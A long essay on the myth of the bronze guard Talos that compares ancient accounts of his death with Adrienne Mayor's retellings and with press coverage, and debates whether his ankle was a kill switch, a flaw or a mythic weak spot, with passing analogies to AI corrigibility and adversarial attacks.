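| The ichor flows like molten lead, and Talos falls with a crash | Apollonius |

Most of the additions come between the promise and the removal of the nail. Apollodorus doesn't explain how Medea got from one to the other, so anyone who retells his version at length has to invent something. Mayor's bargain is a sensible invention and makes a good scene. But nearly everything we learn about Talos's mind in her retelling comes from it, including his wish for immortality, his fear and his decision.

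Retellings that include the bargain leave out much of Apollonius's version. If someone removes the nail, Talos does not need to graze his ankle on a rock, so the evil eye and the wound are gone, though his ichor still flows like melted lead. Medea also has to be closer to him. In the poem she stays on the ship, out of range, but in Mayor's 2019 essay the Argonauts anchor in the bay and cower on the beach.

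### The sources in *Gods and Robots*

The book is more careful than the film and the essays, though not consistently. Mayor retells Apollonius's scene well, from Medea's stare to the cut ankle and the fall.

Just before this, however, Mayor writes that in the *Argonautica* Medea uses her knowledge that Hephaestus built the robot with a single vein and sealed it with a bronze nail or bolt. None of this is in the poem. Apollonius doesn't say that Hephaestus made Talos, and Medea's speech suggests that she knows very little about him. The nail plays no part in Mayor's account of Talos's death, because the rock opens the vein without it.

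She then describes what she calls older versions, in which Medea drugs Talos, makes him see his own violent death, and finally works on his emotions and promises him immortality. He agrees to have the bolt removed. No surviving author tells these events as one story. Apollodorus gives the drugs and the promise as alternatives and attributes them to different people. The visions may be based on the phantoms in Apollonius, although he never describes what Talos sees. It is also uncertain whether these versions are older than Apollonius.

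Mayor discusses the pictures separately from the texts and usually points out where the two differ. She notes that Talos has wings on the coins of Phaistos but in no surviving text, and that no written account involves Castor and Pollux in his death. She infers from the vases that a version with the twins has been lost. In her introduction, she also warns against projecting modern ideas of technology onto antiquity.

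Some of this caution is missing from her shorter pieces. In the book, she reports that one scholar saw a tear falling from Talos's right eye on the Ruvo vase, but adds that the line might be a seam in the metal, like other reddish lines on his body. In her article for Rorotoko, she writes without qualification that the painter dabbed a teardrop on his cheek. The TED-Ed film ends with the same tear, as a sign of the dying automaton's despair.

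The 1963 film also affected the book. Mayor writes that modern audiences pity the giant because Medea tricks him unfairly, although Medea isn't in the film's scene with him. Colavito pointed out this mistake in 2018, in a critique he wrote before he had read the whole book. He also accused Mayor of favouring the version with the nail and giving only "lip service" to another. She replied in the comments that she discusses the many versions in detail. She does so for the pictures and the wound in Apollonius, but where she describes the drugs and the promise, she doesn't mention in her main text that the surviving source gives them as alternatives.

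The combination also affects Mayor's argument with the historian Minsoo Kang, who holds that the Greeks imagined Talos as a living creature, not a mechanical one. Mayor objects that Kang has read a passage of the *Argonautica* superficially, and asks what living creature has a metal body and a circulatory system sealed with a bolt. But in that passage Apollonius introduces Talos as a survivor of the bronze race, and the poem mentions no bolt. Mayor can cite Apollodorus, and probably the vases, for the bolt, but they don't show that Kang misread Apollonius.

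### Reviews and news reports

Some writers who covered Mayor's work attributed the combined story to Apollonius. In a 2019 Stanford News article, Alex Shashkevich wrote, citing Mayor, that Medea defeats Talos in the *Argonautica* by removing a bolt at his ankle. Phys.org republished the article on 1 March 2019. Shashkevich may have introduced the mistake when condensing an interview, but it is close to what Mayor wrote about the nail in her own book.

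A review in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* contains the same error, which is more surprising there because the reviewer has published research on Greek automata and doubts much of Mayor's mechanical interpretation. The reviewer writes that Medea destroys Talos "in Apollonius' Argonautika when she pulls out a pin in his ankle", and argues from this that removing the pin would have made Greek readers think of mechanics, while Medea's drugs and spells would have seemed beyond anyone's understanding. In the poem she kills Talos with a spell, so by the reviewer's own distinction the scene counts as magic.

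These mistakes also make the evidence look older than it is. The earliest surviving text in which Medea draws out the nail is the *Library*, which is at least two centuries later than the *Argonautica*. In the TED-Ed film, Mayor says that the story was first recorded in about 700 BCE. She says this just after telling a version that includes the bargain, so viewers will naturally assume that the bargain is equally old.

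Smithsonian magazine's *Was Talos, the Bronze Automaton Who Guarded the Island of Crete* begins by quoting the *Argonautica* and summarising the spell correctly. It then claims that the poem describes Talos's "internal computational system" in depth, along with some of the wiring. The lines it quotes as proof mention only a vein at the ankle and the thin skin over it, which Apollonius describes in about two lines. The article then adds a nail or bolt without saying that it comes from a different author.

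The same article reports that Gregory Nagy, a Harvard scholar of Greek literature, said Apollonius chose the word for "vein" instead of the simple word for "pipe". In fact, Apollonius writes *syrinx*, the word for a pipe, and Apollodorus uses the ordinary word for a vein. The magazine paraphrases Nagy, so the mistake may not be his.

*Smithsonian* also turns Medea's attack into three stages. She tries to hypnotise Talos, then plays on his fear of death, and finally promises to make him immortal. Mayor tells the magazine that some older accounts suggest Talos might have human-like emotions, and compares Medea to a hacker who exploits a system's weaknesses.

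Reviewers of *Gods and Robots* produced further combinations. In The Economist's *Mechanical beasts and where to find them*, Medea mesmerises Talos and then removes a rivet, which combines Apollonius's spell with Apollodorus's nail. The reviewer then asks whether Talos must have a mind if mind control works on him. In Prospect, Medea puts him into a magic sleep and cuts the membrane. The membrane is from Apollonius, but the sleep seems to come from the story of the serpent that guards the fleece. Peter Stothard, in The Spectator, credits Medea with "thought-rays" and knowledge of a weak mechanical spot, though Apollonius gives her no such knowledge.

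Other writers kept closer to the ancient texts. In Science News' *Our fascination with robots goes all the way back to antiquity*, Medea's glare makes Talos stumble and cut himself, as in the poem. Brouwers lists the *Library*'s three accounts of Talos's death as separate versions. Anyone who went back to the sources could therefore tell them apart easily enough.

Greek authors often combined versions too. Apollonius reworked older stories about the *Argo*, and the author of the *Library* sometimes switched sources without telling his readers. As *Myth and the Fantastic* points out, every surviving version of Jason's story revises it. Mayor has as much right as they did to tell a new version, and hers is clear and memorable. But she also uses the story as evidence of what the Greeks thought about artificial minds, so it matters that she, not a Greek author, added Talos's consent.

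## Was the weak point a kill switch or a flaw?

Writers who treat Talos as a machine explain his ankle in two main ways. *When the Gods Made Workers*, a blog post that starts from a US congressional bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, presents the nail as a kill switch and "a design feature". On this account, whoever built Talos knew that a powerful guard needed an off switch but didn't foresee that an enemy might find it. Mayor treats the ankle as a flaw. In Smithsonian magazine, she calls it his "industrial weak spot" and describes Medea exploiting it. Both explanations assume that somebody designed Talos, but there are others.

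### Four possibilities

| What the ankle could be | What this would mean | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A kill switch | The maker built in a way to stop Talos, for someone with authority to use | A stated purpose, an owner who knows about it, or a scene in which the owner uses it |
| A necessary opening | The maker had to put the ichor in and then close the vein | An account of someone filling or sealing him, or a craft that leaves such a hole |
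| An exploitable flaw | The maker wanted Talos to be invulnerable and left a weakness that an enemy could use | A maker with that aim, and an enemy who finds the weakness |
| A mythic weak spot | Storytellers give an invulnerable body one place where it can die | The same pattern in bodies that nobody built |

Several of these explanations could be true together. A hole the maker needed to fill the vein becomes a flaw once an enemy learns to open it, and so does a kill switch. The mythic weak spot is a different kind of explanation because it concerns the storyteller's needs rather than the maker's intentions. A poet who wants an invulnerable guard to die has to give him a vulnerable place, and a later author may then explain it in terms of bronze-working.

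The kill-switch interpretation needs the most evidence, since it depends on what the maker meant the ankle to do. *When the Gods Made Workers* also describes the golem, a clay figure in Jewish legend. In the best-known version, Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague makes it in the late sixteenth century to protect his community, and brings it to life by writing the Hebrew word *emet*, "truth", on its forehead. When it becomes dangerous, the rabbi, who knows how to stop it, rubs out the first letter, leaving *met*, "death". The legend is far too late to show what Greeks thought about Talos, but it shows how clearly a story can give a maker a way to stop his creation.

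Calling Talos's ankle a kill switch in the same sense requires showing that someone made him, put the closure there on purpose, meant it as a way to stop him, and shared the secret with someone entitled to use it.

### Did anyone make Talos?

Ancient authors disagree about whether Talos was made. Apollodorus reports that some people counted him among the bronze race, while others said that Hephaestus gave him to Minos. Only the second view implies a maker, and even there the verb is "given". Theoi cites this passage for the statement that Hephaestus forged him. That is a fair inference about a bronze man who comes from a smith, but a gift alone doesn't show that he was made. In Apollonius, Zeus gives Talos to Europa, although Talos is a survivor of an ancient people. Greeks also owned slaves, so they could give away human beings. Martin Devecka's *Did the Greeks Believe in Their Robots?*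 (2013) quotes Aristotle's description of a slave as "a kind of ensouled property".

Translators of the *Library* disagree about whether the Talos who came from Hephaestus was a man or a bull. In Frazer's version, Talos is a bronze man, though some call him a bull. In Keith Aldrich's, which Theoi uses, those who trace him to Hephaestus say he was a bull. Frazer is closer to the Greek, where the words "bronze man" come right after the statement that Hephaestus gave Talos to Minos.

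In the translation on Theoi, the *Suda*'s summary of Simonides calls Talos "the crafted man". If that description goes back to Simonides himself, he was already presenting Talos as manufactured by the early fifth century BCE, well before Apollonius. Ryoko Umemoto's *The Duality of Talos in Apollonius of Rhodes's 'Argonautica'* also credits Simonides with the story of Hephaestus's gift. However, a Byzantine compiler who knew the later tradition could have added the word "crafted".

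Apollonius takes the opposite view. In the translation that Umemoto quotes, Talos is the last of a race of men "born from ash trees". Hesiod says Zeus made the bronze race, so Apollonius's Talos has a maker only in the distant sense that everyone of that race does.

Cinaethon reverses the relationship by making Talos the father of Hephaestus. Pausanias, who preserves this genealogy, adds that Greek legends generally differ from one another, and genealogies most of all. Cinaethon may not have meant the bronze guardian. William Smith's dictionary gives the father of Hephaestus a separate entry, as a second Talos. Mythopedia combines more traditions in its family tree for Talos and gives him two possible fathers, the ash-tree nymphs as his mother, several brothers, and two sons called Phaestus and Leucus. Some of these relatives may belong to other men of the same name.

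Some modern scholars look for an origin behind all these accounts. Frazer thought that Talos had been a bronze image of the sun in the form of a man with a bull's head. Colavito also traces Talos to a Cretan sun god. In this account, people came to identify the god with his bronze statue and, once the Greeks had clockwork, with a self-moving machine. At the statue stage, craftsmen had made the body but the life inside it was the god's, so a Talos with a maker need not have been a machine.

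### Kang and Mayor

Kang denies that the Greeks thought of Talos as mechanical. In *Sublime Dreams of Living Machines*, his history of automata, he calls Talos "very much a living creature". Circo del Herrero's *On Reading the Talos Myth*, a post on a novelist's blog, quotes Mayor's explanation of Kang's reason. Kang thinks that what automata meant to people before modern times "had little to do with mechanistic ideas". His history does cover antiquity, however. Writing about the book for Rorotoko, he begins with inventors such as Hero of Alexandria, who designed moving figures of people, animals and gods.

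In a reply quoted in the same post, Mayor argues that ancient sources describe Talos as "made, not born" and explain his anatomy and movements in mechanical terms. She adds that no living creature has a metal body and a bloodless system sealed by a bolt, and that destroying him took technology.

The phrase "made, not born" is the weakest of these. In her article on products of technology, Mayor attributes it to Hesiod as a description of Talos and Pandora, but Hesiod doesn't mention Talos. None of the ancient passages on Theoi contains the phrase. "The crafted man" in the *Suda* would have supported her argument better.

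Critics have also questioned how much the phrase would prove. Colavito objects that all created life was made. The reviewer in the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* raises a similar problem, noting that Mayor's own book discusses carved gems that show Prometheus hammering together a human skeleton. If people thought that a god had built the human body too, they may not have seen Talos as especially artificial. The reviewer adds that Mayor leaves the question open. Michael Buozis (2020), in *Review of Gods and Robots*, points out that she accepts any figure who was "made, not born" as a technological creation. Much of her disagreement with Kang is therefore about definitions, since he requires a mechanism and she requires only a maker.

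Her second point is about mechanism, where there is little evidence. Devecka reports a test, used by the philosopher Sylvia Berryman and others, that an explanation is mechanical if it describes a whole made of predictably interacting parts. Homer's description of Hephaestus's self-moving tripods comes fairly close to meeting it. Each tripod has golden wheels, and Hephaestus is still attaching the handles and cutting the rivets when a visitor arrives. Devecka asks why he would bother with wheels if he could enchant the tripods and let them walk.

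Talos has a vein, ichor and, in Apollodorus, a nail. These parts explain how he dies, since he loses his ichor much as a dying human being loses blood. But no ancient author explains how the ichor moves his legs or how he recognises a ship.

Devecka's main argument supports Mayor more. He largely accepts Berryman's view that Homer's crafted beings are magical, but argues that Athenians of the fifth and fourth centuries BCE could read the same stories mechanically. The comic poet Philippus, for example, seems to have explained the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus by the quicksilver inside them. An Athenian looking at one of the Talos vases could have understood Talos mechanically too, whatever the myth had meant before.

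Apollonius had even more reason to do so. Devecka describes a procession under Ptolemy II of Egypt, in whose reign the *Argonautica* was probably written. The procession included a mechanical statue of the nymph Nysa that stood up, poured milk from a golden vessel and sat down again. Apollonius could therefore have known of working automata, yet he traced Talos's origin to ash trees. He may have wanted to keep the machinery of his own day out of a story about heroes, but his choice fits Kang's view better than Mayor's.

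Third, Mayor asks what living creature has such a body. Homer's Aphrodite has ichor instead of blood and isn't considered a machine, which answers part of the question. The combination of bronze and bolt is still a difficulty for Kang, but only in Apollodorus's version and perhaps on the vases.

The two scholars also disagree less than their exchange suggests. In Engelsberg Ideas, Mayor calls Talos "half-machine, half-human". If that is correct, Kang underestimates how mechanical Talos is but is right to see something alive in him.

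### The tools on the vases

Mayor's last argument is that technology both created and destroyed Talos, because removing the bolt took a tool. This depends on the Athenian vases. The fragment from Spina shows Medea holding a blade, and the krater from Montesarchio shows a kneeling youth using a tool on Talos's ankle.

Mayor compares these with a krater of about 420 BCE by the Polion Painter, which shows Hera stuck in another of Hephaestus's inventions, a throne designed to trap her when she sat down. As Mayor describes the scene, Hephaestus is ready to tell the others how the throne opens, while the satyr Silenus arrives with a tool for its locks. She concludes that painters used tools to emphasise that craftsmanship had produced both the throne and Talos.

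But people also use tools on living bodies, which is why the Montesarchio picture could pass for a scene of medical treatment. The blade on the Spina fragment could open a living man's vein. Not every version of the death requires a tool, either. In Apollonius's version a sharp stone is enough, and Apollodorus doesn't say how Medea pulled out the nail.

The small round object on the ankle in the Montesarchio picture is better evidence than the tool. If the man is Talos and the object is a nail, the painter imagined a body with a metal fastener in it, and somebody must have put it there.

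Mayor also sees tools in the decorative borders. The pattern round the top of the Ruvo krater looks to her like closed pincers or a wrench gripping the head of a nail. She sees the same motif on the vase with Hera's throne, and a related one, like a blacksmith's tongs, above a picture of Pandora. The British Museum describes the Pandora border as a conventional dart and lotus pattern, while specialists Mayor consulted thought it was an unusual variation on a leaf moulding. Mayor presents her own reading of that border as speculation. Even if she is right, a border of tools would only suggest that Hephaestus made Talos, and would not explain what the nail was for.

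### Who put the nail there, and why?

Someone has to put a nail in, so Apollodorus's version does suggest that the vein was closed on purpose, though he never says by whom. Frazer's translation has the nail "rammed home", which sounds like a smith's work, but in Aldrich's a bronze stud holds the lower end of the vessel in place, more a fastening than a plug. In both translations, the ichor runs out when Medea removes the nail or stud.

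Apollodorus gives two opinions about Talos's origin and then describes his body without connecting the nail to either. The nail fits a bronze man from Hephaestus's workshop much better than one descended from ash trees, so whoever first described it probably had a maker in mind. Apollonius's membrane doesn't suggest a maker in the same way, because it is simply part of Talos's body. Sophocles's bolt is harder to judge, because the ancient note on his play describes it as Talos's fated weak point, and a weak point could be fated whether or not Talos had a maker.

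Calling the nail a kill switch is a much bigger step than calling it a deliberate closure. The nail at the end of the vein keeps the ichor in. Pulling it out will stop Talos, just as unplugging a wine jar will empty it, but the potter provided the plug to hold the wine. Apollodorus gives no sign that the nail was meant for stopping Talos.

The fact that removing the nail kills Talos doesn't rule out a kill switch, because a kill switch can destroy the machine it stops. Still, no ancient author suggests that anyone could refill Talos or replace the nail. By contrast, *When the Gods Made Workers* mentions a Chinese story in which the maker can revive his machine. In the *Liezi*, a collection compiled in the third or fourth century CE from older material, the craftsman Yan Shi presents a mechanical man to King Mu. It winks at the king's concubines, and the king orders it destroyed. Yan Shi opens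 it to show the leather, wood, glue and lacquer inside, and when the parts are put back together, it comes to life again.

The winking also gives the king a reason to want the figure stopped. In the surviving versions of Talos's death, nobody on Crete has such a reason. Talos never attacks Minos or Europa, and Apollodorus has him pelting the *Argo* with stones "as usual". *When the Gods Made Workers* counts him among artificial beings that eventually go beyond their task, but he dies while carrying out his.

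Explaining the nail as a plug requires fewer assumptions than explaining it as a kill switch, because the nail doesn't need a hidden second purpose. If someone made Talos and put ichor in him, he needed an opening, and the nail closes it. Cook's theory that the vein and nail come from bronze casting would explain why storytellers thought of such an opening. No ancient author describes anyone filling Talos, so the plug explanation is also an inference, but it follows from what the nail does in the story.

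### Did anyone with authority know about it?

A kill switch also needs someone entitled to use it. The obvious candidates are Hephaestus, Zeus, Minos and Europa, but none of them has anything to do with the ankle in the surviving sources. The people who open the vein are enemies. Medea draws out the nail, Poeas shoots an arrow, and on the Montesarchio vase, if it shows Talos, a young man uses a tool. In Apollodorus, Medea evidently knows about the nail, but she has no authority over Talos.

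People now use the idea very differently. In AI safety, as *When the Gods Made Workers* explains, a system is "corrigible" if its own operators can correct it or shut it down.

The vase with Hera's throne shows that Greek painters could imagine a maker who knew how to release his own device. Mayor describes Hephaestus as present and ready to explain. A painter who wanted to show the nail as Hephaestus's own means of stopping Talos could have included Hephaestus in the same way, but scholars haven't identified Hephaestus on any of the three Talos vases.

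A lost work might change this, most likely Sophocles's *Daedalus*. Its title character was a craftsman who worked for Minos, and the play mentioned Talos and, it seems, the bolt. There is no evidence that Sophocles wrote a scene in which Daedalus explained the bolt to Minos, though one is easy to imagine.

### The ankle as a flaw

The flaw reading needs less evidence. It needs a maker who wanted an invulnerable guard, a weakness he left by mistake or couldn't avoid, and an enemy who used it. It doesn't require that anyone intended the ankle as a way to stop Talos, or that an owner knew about it.

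Apollodorus clearly describes an enemy exploiting the weak point. In Apollonius, Medea's spell leads to the wound, but she never mentions the ankle and may not know about it. Mayor's comparison with a hacker therefore fits the poem less well, since a hacker has to find a weakness before using it.

The maker is a bigger problem, because the idea of a designer who tried to make Talos invulnerable and failed at the ankle requires combining two sources. Apollonius describes the otherwise unbreakable body, and Apollodorus mentions the possible maker.

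This objection doesn't rule out a more modest version of the flaw reading. In Apollodorus, someone probably fitted the nail to keep the ichor in, and an enemy killed Talos by removing it. That was certainly a weakness in Crete's defences. Whether it was also a mistake depends on whether Hephaestus could have sealed the vein more safely, which no Greek author discusses.

In Engelsberg Ideas, Mayor connects the flaw with the wider question of how people could disable such a machine once they had set it going, if circumstances changed and somebody needed to interrupt its automatic response. That is a sensible question about machines, but in the myth only the Argonauts want Talos stopped, and he is there to keep people like them away. For Minos, the weak point is a problem because it lets strangers stop his guard.

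An owner who fears losing control of the guard therefore wants a kill switch, but one who fears invaders wants no flaw that would let anyone, or at least anyone else, stop him. The ancient accounts of Talos's death are about invaders rather than an owner's loss of control.

Greek authors did think about controlling things that move by themselves, but in other works. Devecka quotes a passage in which Aristotle imagines tools that work "at the word of command or by intelligent anticipation". In a fifth-century BCE comedy by Crates, a character promises furniture that comes when its owner calls. Plato compares the statues of Daedalus to runaway slaves, because they wander off unless someone ties them down. None of these examples involves an internal part that the owner can remove to stop the device.

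Mayor also discusses a later Talos whose master does need to restrain him, which is closer to her question. In *The Faerie Queene* (1596), the English poet Edmund Spenser gives the knight Artegall an iron servant called Talus, who punishes wrongdoers without mercy. Near the end, Artegall has to hold him back from attacking a slanderer. However, Spenser was writing some eighteen centuries after Apollonius.

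### Achilles, whom nobody built

Achilles poses a problem for anyone who argues that a weak ankle implies a designer, because he had parents and nobody built him. His mother, Thetis, held him by the ankle when she dipped him in the Styx, so the ankle stayed dry. One could call that a flaw in her method, perhaps an unavoidable one, since she had to hold him somewhere, but nobody supposes that she left the ankle dry so that she could stop her son later.

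The story is too late to show where the weak point in Talos's ankle came from, but it shows that a single weak point in an invulnerable body is not evidence of a kill switch. The *Nibelungenlied*, a German epic of about 1200, has another example. Siegfried bathes in a dragon's blood, which hardens his skin everywhere except where a leaf has stuck to his back. He too was born in the ordinary way, and an enemy learns where the spot is and kills him.

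Umemoto argues from the resemblance to Achilles that Apollonius presents the dying Talos as human. She adds that the narrator, horrified at the killing, fears that someone can harm "us" from afar as Talos was harmed, which in her view makes Talos one of us. The wording doesn't quite require that reading, because the narrator also remarks that Talos succumbed "though made of bronze". He may mean that if even a bronze man can die this way, ordinary people have still more to fear. But Medea also calls Talos a man, and Agatharchides counted him among living things when remarking on Talos's ankle. At least some Greeks evidently found it natural to compare him with other living bodies.

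The nail distinguishes Talos from Achilles and Siegfried. In Apollonius's version, which has no nail, Talos is a bronze man with one soft place, and his ankle is best described as a mythic weak spot. In Apollodorus's version, somebody presumably put the nail there, most likely to keep the ichor in.

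## Was Talos manipulated through his own desires?

Mayor sees two weaknesses in Talos, his ankle and his mind. In 2019 James Pethokoukis interviewed her for AEIdeas, the blog of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank. Smithsonian magazine quotes her as saying in that interview that neither Talos's maker nor the person who deployed him expected him to "develop his own desires and make decisions on his own". She said much the same that year on *Mindscape*, the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast, adding that Talos steps out of the role of a pure machine when he accepts Medea's offer. Carroll replied that this seemed "like bad programming, honestly", because Talos was only supposed to run round Crete and throw boulders.

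Mayor's interviews and essays add up to an argument in four steps:

1. Hephaestus made Talos only to guard Crete.
2. Talos came to want immortality and to fear death, although nobody had meant him to.
3. Medea guessed that he had these feelings and used them to get at the bolt in his ankle.
4. A made being can therefore fail at its task because of wishes that its maker did not foresee.

In the part of the AEIdeas interview that Marshal Zeringue's *Adrienne Mayor* (2019) reprints, Pethokoukis asks what the Greeks would have made of Silicon Valley. Mayor answers that they would have thought of Pandora, whom the gods gave as a bride to Epimetheus. She explains that his name means "hindsight" and that his brother Prometheus's name means "foresight". But Pandora does exactly what the gods made her to do, and her husband is the one who fails to look ahead. Of Pandora and Talos, only Talos could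 illustrate a made being whose wishes surprised its maker.

The evidence that Talos was manipulated through his own desires is half a sentence in Apollodorus, where Medea promises to make him immortal and draws out the nail. In the other versions of his death, nobody offers him anything he wants.

### What the promise implies

Apollodorus clearly describes a guard, but Mayor infers that Talos was made for this and nothing else. Colavito objects that no Greek source mentions programming in the modern sense. Mayor puts "programmed" in quotation marks in her Engelsberg Ideas essay, so she may mean little more than that Talos had fixed duties. But the word affects the argument, because any wish of his own would be surprising if Talos were a programmed machine. It is no more surprising for a bronze man with a job to want to live than for a human watchman.

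Medea's promise of immortality is good evidence that Talos could want something, since it could hardly have deceived him if he didn't care about living forever. He also had to understand what she said. Benjamin Eldon Stevens, whose chapter appears in Domouzi and Bär's *Artificial intelligence in Greek and Roman epic* (2024), argues that language provides common ground between human and non-human characters in ancient epic. The *Library* is not an epic, but the point applies to a Talos who listens to an offer and believes it.

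Mayor also says that Talos developed these desires, which means he must have changed. *Smithsonian* suggests that he may have picked up some human traits through long exposure to people, since he lived on earth, while Hephaestus's self-moving tripods and golden maidens served the gods. No ancient account of the bronze Talos describes this. He tries to drive away the strangers he meets on Crete, and the *Minos*, the only text in which he tours the villages, makes him an ordinary man. Apollodorus's sentence fits just as well with a Talos who had wanted immortality from the start.

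His fear of death is also an addition, since Apollodorus mentions no fear and someone can want immortality without being afraid. *Acts of Creation*, the Washington Examiner's review of *Gods and Robots*, gives the fear a different cause. Medea makes Talos self-aware, which terrifies him because he realises that he can die, and only then suggests a treatment. Both versions describe manipulation, but Mayor's Medea exploits a wish that Talos already has, while the reviewer's Medea creates the fear that she exploits. A maker would learn from Mayor's version to notice what his guard wants, and from the reviewer's to keep strangers from talking to it.

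Mayor adds that Talos was unaware of his own nature, but in Apollodorus he only has to be wrong about Medea. He could know that he is made of bronze and still believe that a famous sorceress will make him immortal.

Medea offers youth to people in other stories, so she may have tried the same offer on Talos because it usually works. In that case, she wouldn't have needed to make what Mayor calls a "clever guess." If she did have to guess, the guess was safe, because most living things avoid death.

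Nothing in the *Library* supports the claim that Talos's makers were surprised by what he wanted. Neither Hephaestus nor Minos even learns of his death. Hephaestus might not have been surprised anyway, since in Homer he makes golden maidens with understanding and speech, and presumably he expected servants made this way to have thoughts.

Talos's wish for immortality could even have come from his task. He can protect Crete only while he is alive, so a guard who cared only about his duty would still have a reason to accept Medea's offer. She could then have appealed to his wish to keep guarding, without needing to find any human feeling in him, and his maker's mistake would have been failing to think through the consequences of the task he set. Apollodorus doesn't say why Talos wanted to live, so this explanation is no better attested than Mayor's, but it shows that Talos could have wanted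 immortality without having developed desires beyond his purpose.

The *Washington Examiner*'s reviewer, though sympathetic to Mayor, raises another difficulty. The reviewer argues that makers know their products completely because they have to work out every part before building them. "Our creations rarely surprise us," the reviewer writes, whereas our children do. The exceptions are design faults and behaviour that the maker could not or did not work out in advance. On this view, the more thoroughly Hephaestus designed Talos, the less likely he was to overlook a desire for immortality. Mayor's emphasis on Talos as a product of craft is therefore in tension with her emphasis on his unexpected wishes.

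The reviewer, who builds such systems, then compares machine learning to having children. Developers run very many small experiments and keep what works, without knowing exactly how the result will behave. In Engelsberg Ideas, Mayor similarly calls Talos a forerunner of AI systems whose decisions their makers can't explain. Her lesson about unforeseen wishes suits such systems well but is less suited to a bronze man from a smith's workshop, and no Greek author suggests that Hephaestus found Talos hard to understand.

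According to The Economist, some people see Talos as a tragic figure who blindly follows his programming, like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In that reading, Talos fails because he can't depart from his instructions, whereas in Mayor's he fails because he does. The ancient texts describe a guard at his post and a false promise, but they don't give enough detail to show which reading is right.

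One ancient version does support a smaller claim, that Medea manipulated Talos through something he presumably wanted. She falsely promised it to him, and he died as a result. This was manipulation even if she snatched out the nail without his agreement, because she had still used his wish to get close to him. The text doesn't include an account of how he came to have the wish, or a maker who failed to foresee it.

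### Why would someone with ichor want immortality?

Talos has the fluid of the immortal gods in his vein, so it seems odd to tempt him with immortality. In an earlier critique of Mayor, Colavito insists that ichor is "not robot juice" but the essence of the gods, in which case Talos should already have what Medea is offering. The oddity can't be blamed on Apollodorus mixing his sources, because the promise and the ichor come in the same half-sentence, and whoever told this version apparently saw no contradiction.

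The simplest reply is that Talos dies in this story when he loses his ichor, so he isn't immortal in the way Aphrodite is, and Medea is offering him something he lacks. In Apollonius, too, Medea leaves open whether Talos has everlasting life.

Mayor's explanation on *Mindscape* is more mechanical. Ichor makes the gods immortal, but Talos's survival depends on the bolt that keeps it in. She also says both that he wants to become invulnerable and that he wants to go on for ever, which are different wishes. Talos might never grow old and still fear bleeding to death, in which case he wants protection for his one weak point. The Greek word for "immortal" literally means "deathless" and could cover both wishes.

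Another story shows that Greek poets didn't always treat ichor as a guarantee of immortality. As the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* mentions in its review of *Gods and Robots*, Medea strengthens Jason with ichor from Prometheus. In Apollonius, the ichor drips from the tortured Prometheus onto the ground, and from it grows the plant that Medea uses for an ointment that protects Jason for a single day. The comparison with Talos is loose, because Jason wears the ointment on his skin while Talos has ichor inside him.

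The objection therefore creates a problem for Mayor's version of the scene, though it doesn't make the promise absurd. If Talos knew that he could die only through the nail, he should have refused to let anyone pull it out. Either he didn't know what the nail was for, or Medea took it without asking. Mayor claims that he doesn't understand his own nature, and the best reason for this claim is probably that it makes his consent believable. But Mayor added the consent herself, and a storyteller who left it out would not need Talos to be ignorant.

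### Can a robot be bewitched?

In his best-known objection, which concerns the evil eye, Colavito writes that a sentient being might succumb to hypnosis or go mad because of ghosts, but "a programmed robot would not". He concludes that Greek authors treated Talos as sentient. He weakens his case slightly by saying that in Apollonius's poem a nail comes loose when Talos grazes his ankle, although the poem has only a membrane. But his objection is about the spell, so it doesn't depend on that detail.

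The Economist's reviewer argues from the same observation that if Medea's mind control works on Talos, he must have a mind and be more than a machine. Colavito agrees that bewitching requires a mind but assumes that a robot can't have one, while the reviewer takes the story as a reason to think that this one does. Mayor is on the reviewer's side, since she describes Talos as partly human. Colavito's argument works against her only if one accepts his narrower definition of a robot.

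The assumption they share is open to question. Medea's stare and song also work on the serpent that guards the fleece, so hypnosis doesn't work only on human beings. *Smithsonian* suggests that it does when it lists hypnosis among the tools that shouldn't affect Talos. Buxton also mentions the many literary accounts of sorceresses who draw down the moon, and nobody supposes that they persuade it. The moon was also a goddess, so this isn't a clear example of magic on a lifeless object, but it shows that a spell could move something by compulsion, and so bewitching Talos needn't involve his beliefs.

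Colavito's claim about what robots can do is also too strong as a generalization. Radanliev (2026), in *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, compares Talos's defeat to an adversarial attack, in which someone gives an AI system an input designed to make it go wrong. For example, small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a program misidentify what the image shows. This can happen without the program feeling fear or believing in ghosts. So a programmed machine could, in principle, go wrong because of something Medea put before its eyes, though Apollonius had nothing like this in mind.

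Neither the objection nor the replies settle whether Medea manipulated Talos through his desires, because in Apollonius's version she doesn't use them. Her spell makes Talos stumble while he keeps trying to do his job. The promise is much better evidence of a mind, since Talos has to understand it and care about it. Colavito would have no reason to disagree. He thinks Talos was sentient, but denies that the Greeks thought of him as a machine whose sentience needed explaining.

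Apollonius may show a different kind of change in Talos. In a chapter of *Artificial intelligence in Greek and Roman epic*, Genevieve Liveley argues that Talos begins as an "it" and becomes a "he". Her evidence is that Medea refers to him as human and that he falls like a tree, as slain soldiers do elsewhere in epic. This is the closest the poem comes to Mayor's idea of a machine that acquires human qualities. But the change is in how the poet presents Talos, and readers feel it most strongly as he dies. Talos doesn't develop a new desire that Medea discovers and exploits.

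### The same trick on human victims

Medea also uses offers and gifts to destroy human victims. She destroys Pelias by offering his daughters a treatment that she says will make him young again. In the next chapter of the *Library*, she sends a poisoned robe to Glauce, the princess for whom Jason has left her. When Glauce puts it on, it burns her to death, along with her father, who tries to save her. In Apollonius, Medea and Jason lure her brother Apsyrtus into an ambush with gifts, the finest of which is another robe, and she scatters drugs into the air to entice him further.

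These victims are all human, and Medea traps each of them by offering something attractive. Nobody explains their deaths by saying that they had developed unexpected desires. If Talos falls for a similar trick, this shows that he is like them and is no reason to think that anyone built him.

Mayor could answer that this resemblance is what interests her. Persuasion ought to work only on people, so if it works on a bronze automaton, the automaton must have something human in it. This reasoning is sound if Talos is an automaton, but the trick can't show that he is one. The evidence for that is chiefly the nail and the opinion that he came from Hephaestus.

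Apollodorus also reports the opinion that Talos belonged to the bronze race. The men of that race were violent, but they were still people, and people commonly want to live. If Talos was one of them, he had no maker who could be surprised by his wish, and the wish needs no more explanation than the daughters' love for their father. Mayor's argument requires that Hephaestus made Talos, but Apollodorus doesn't say which origin went with the promise, and his sentence about it makes equal sense with either.

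### Did Medea hack Talos?

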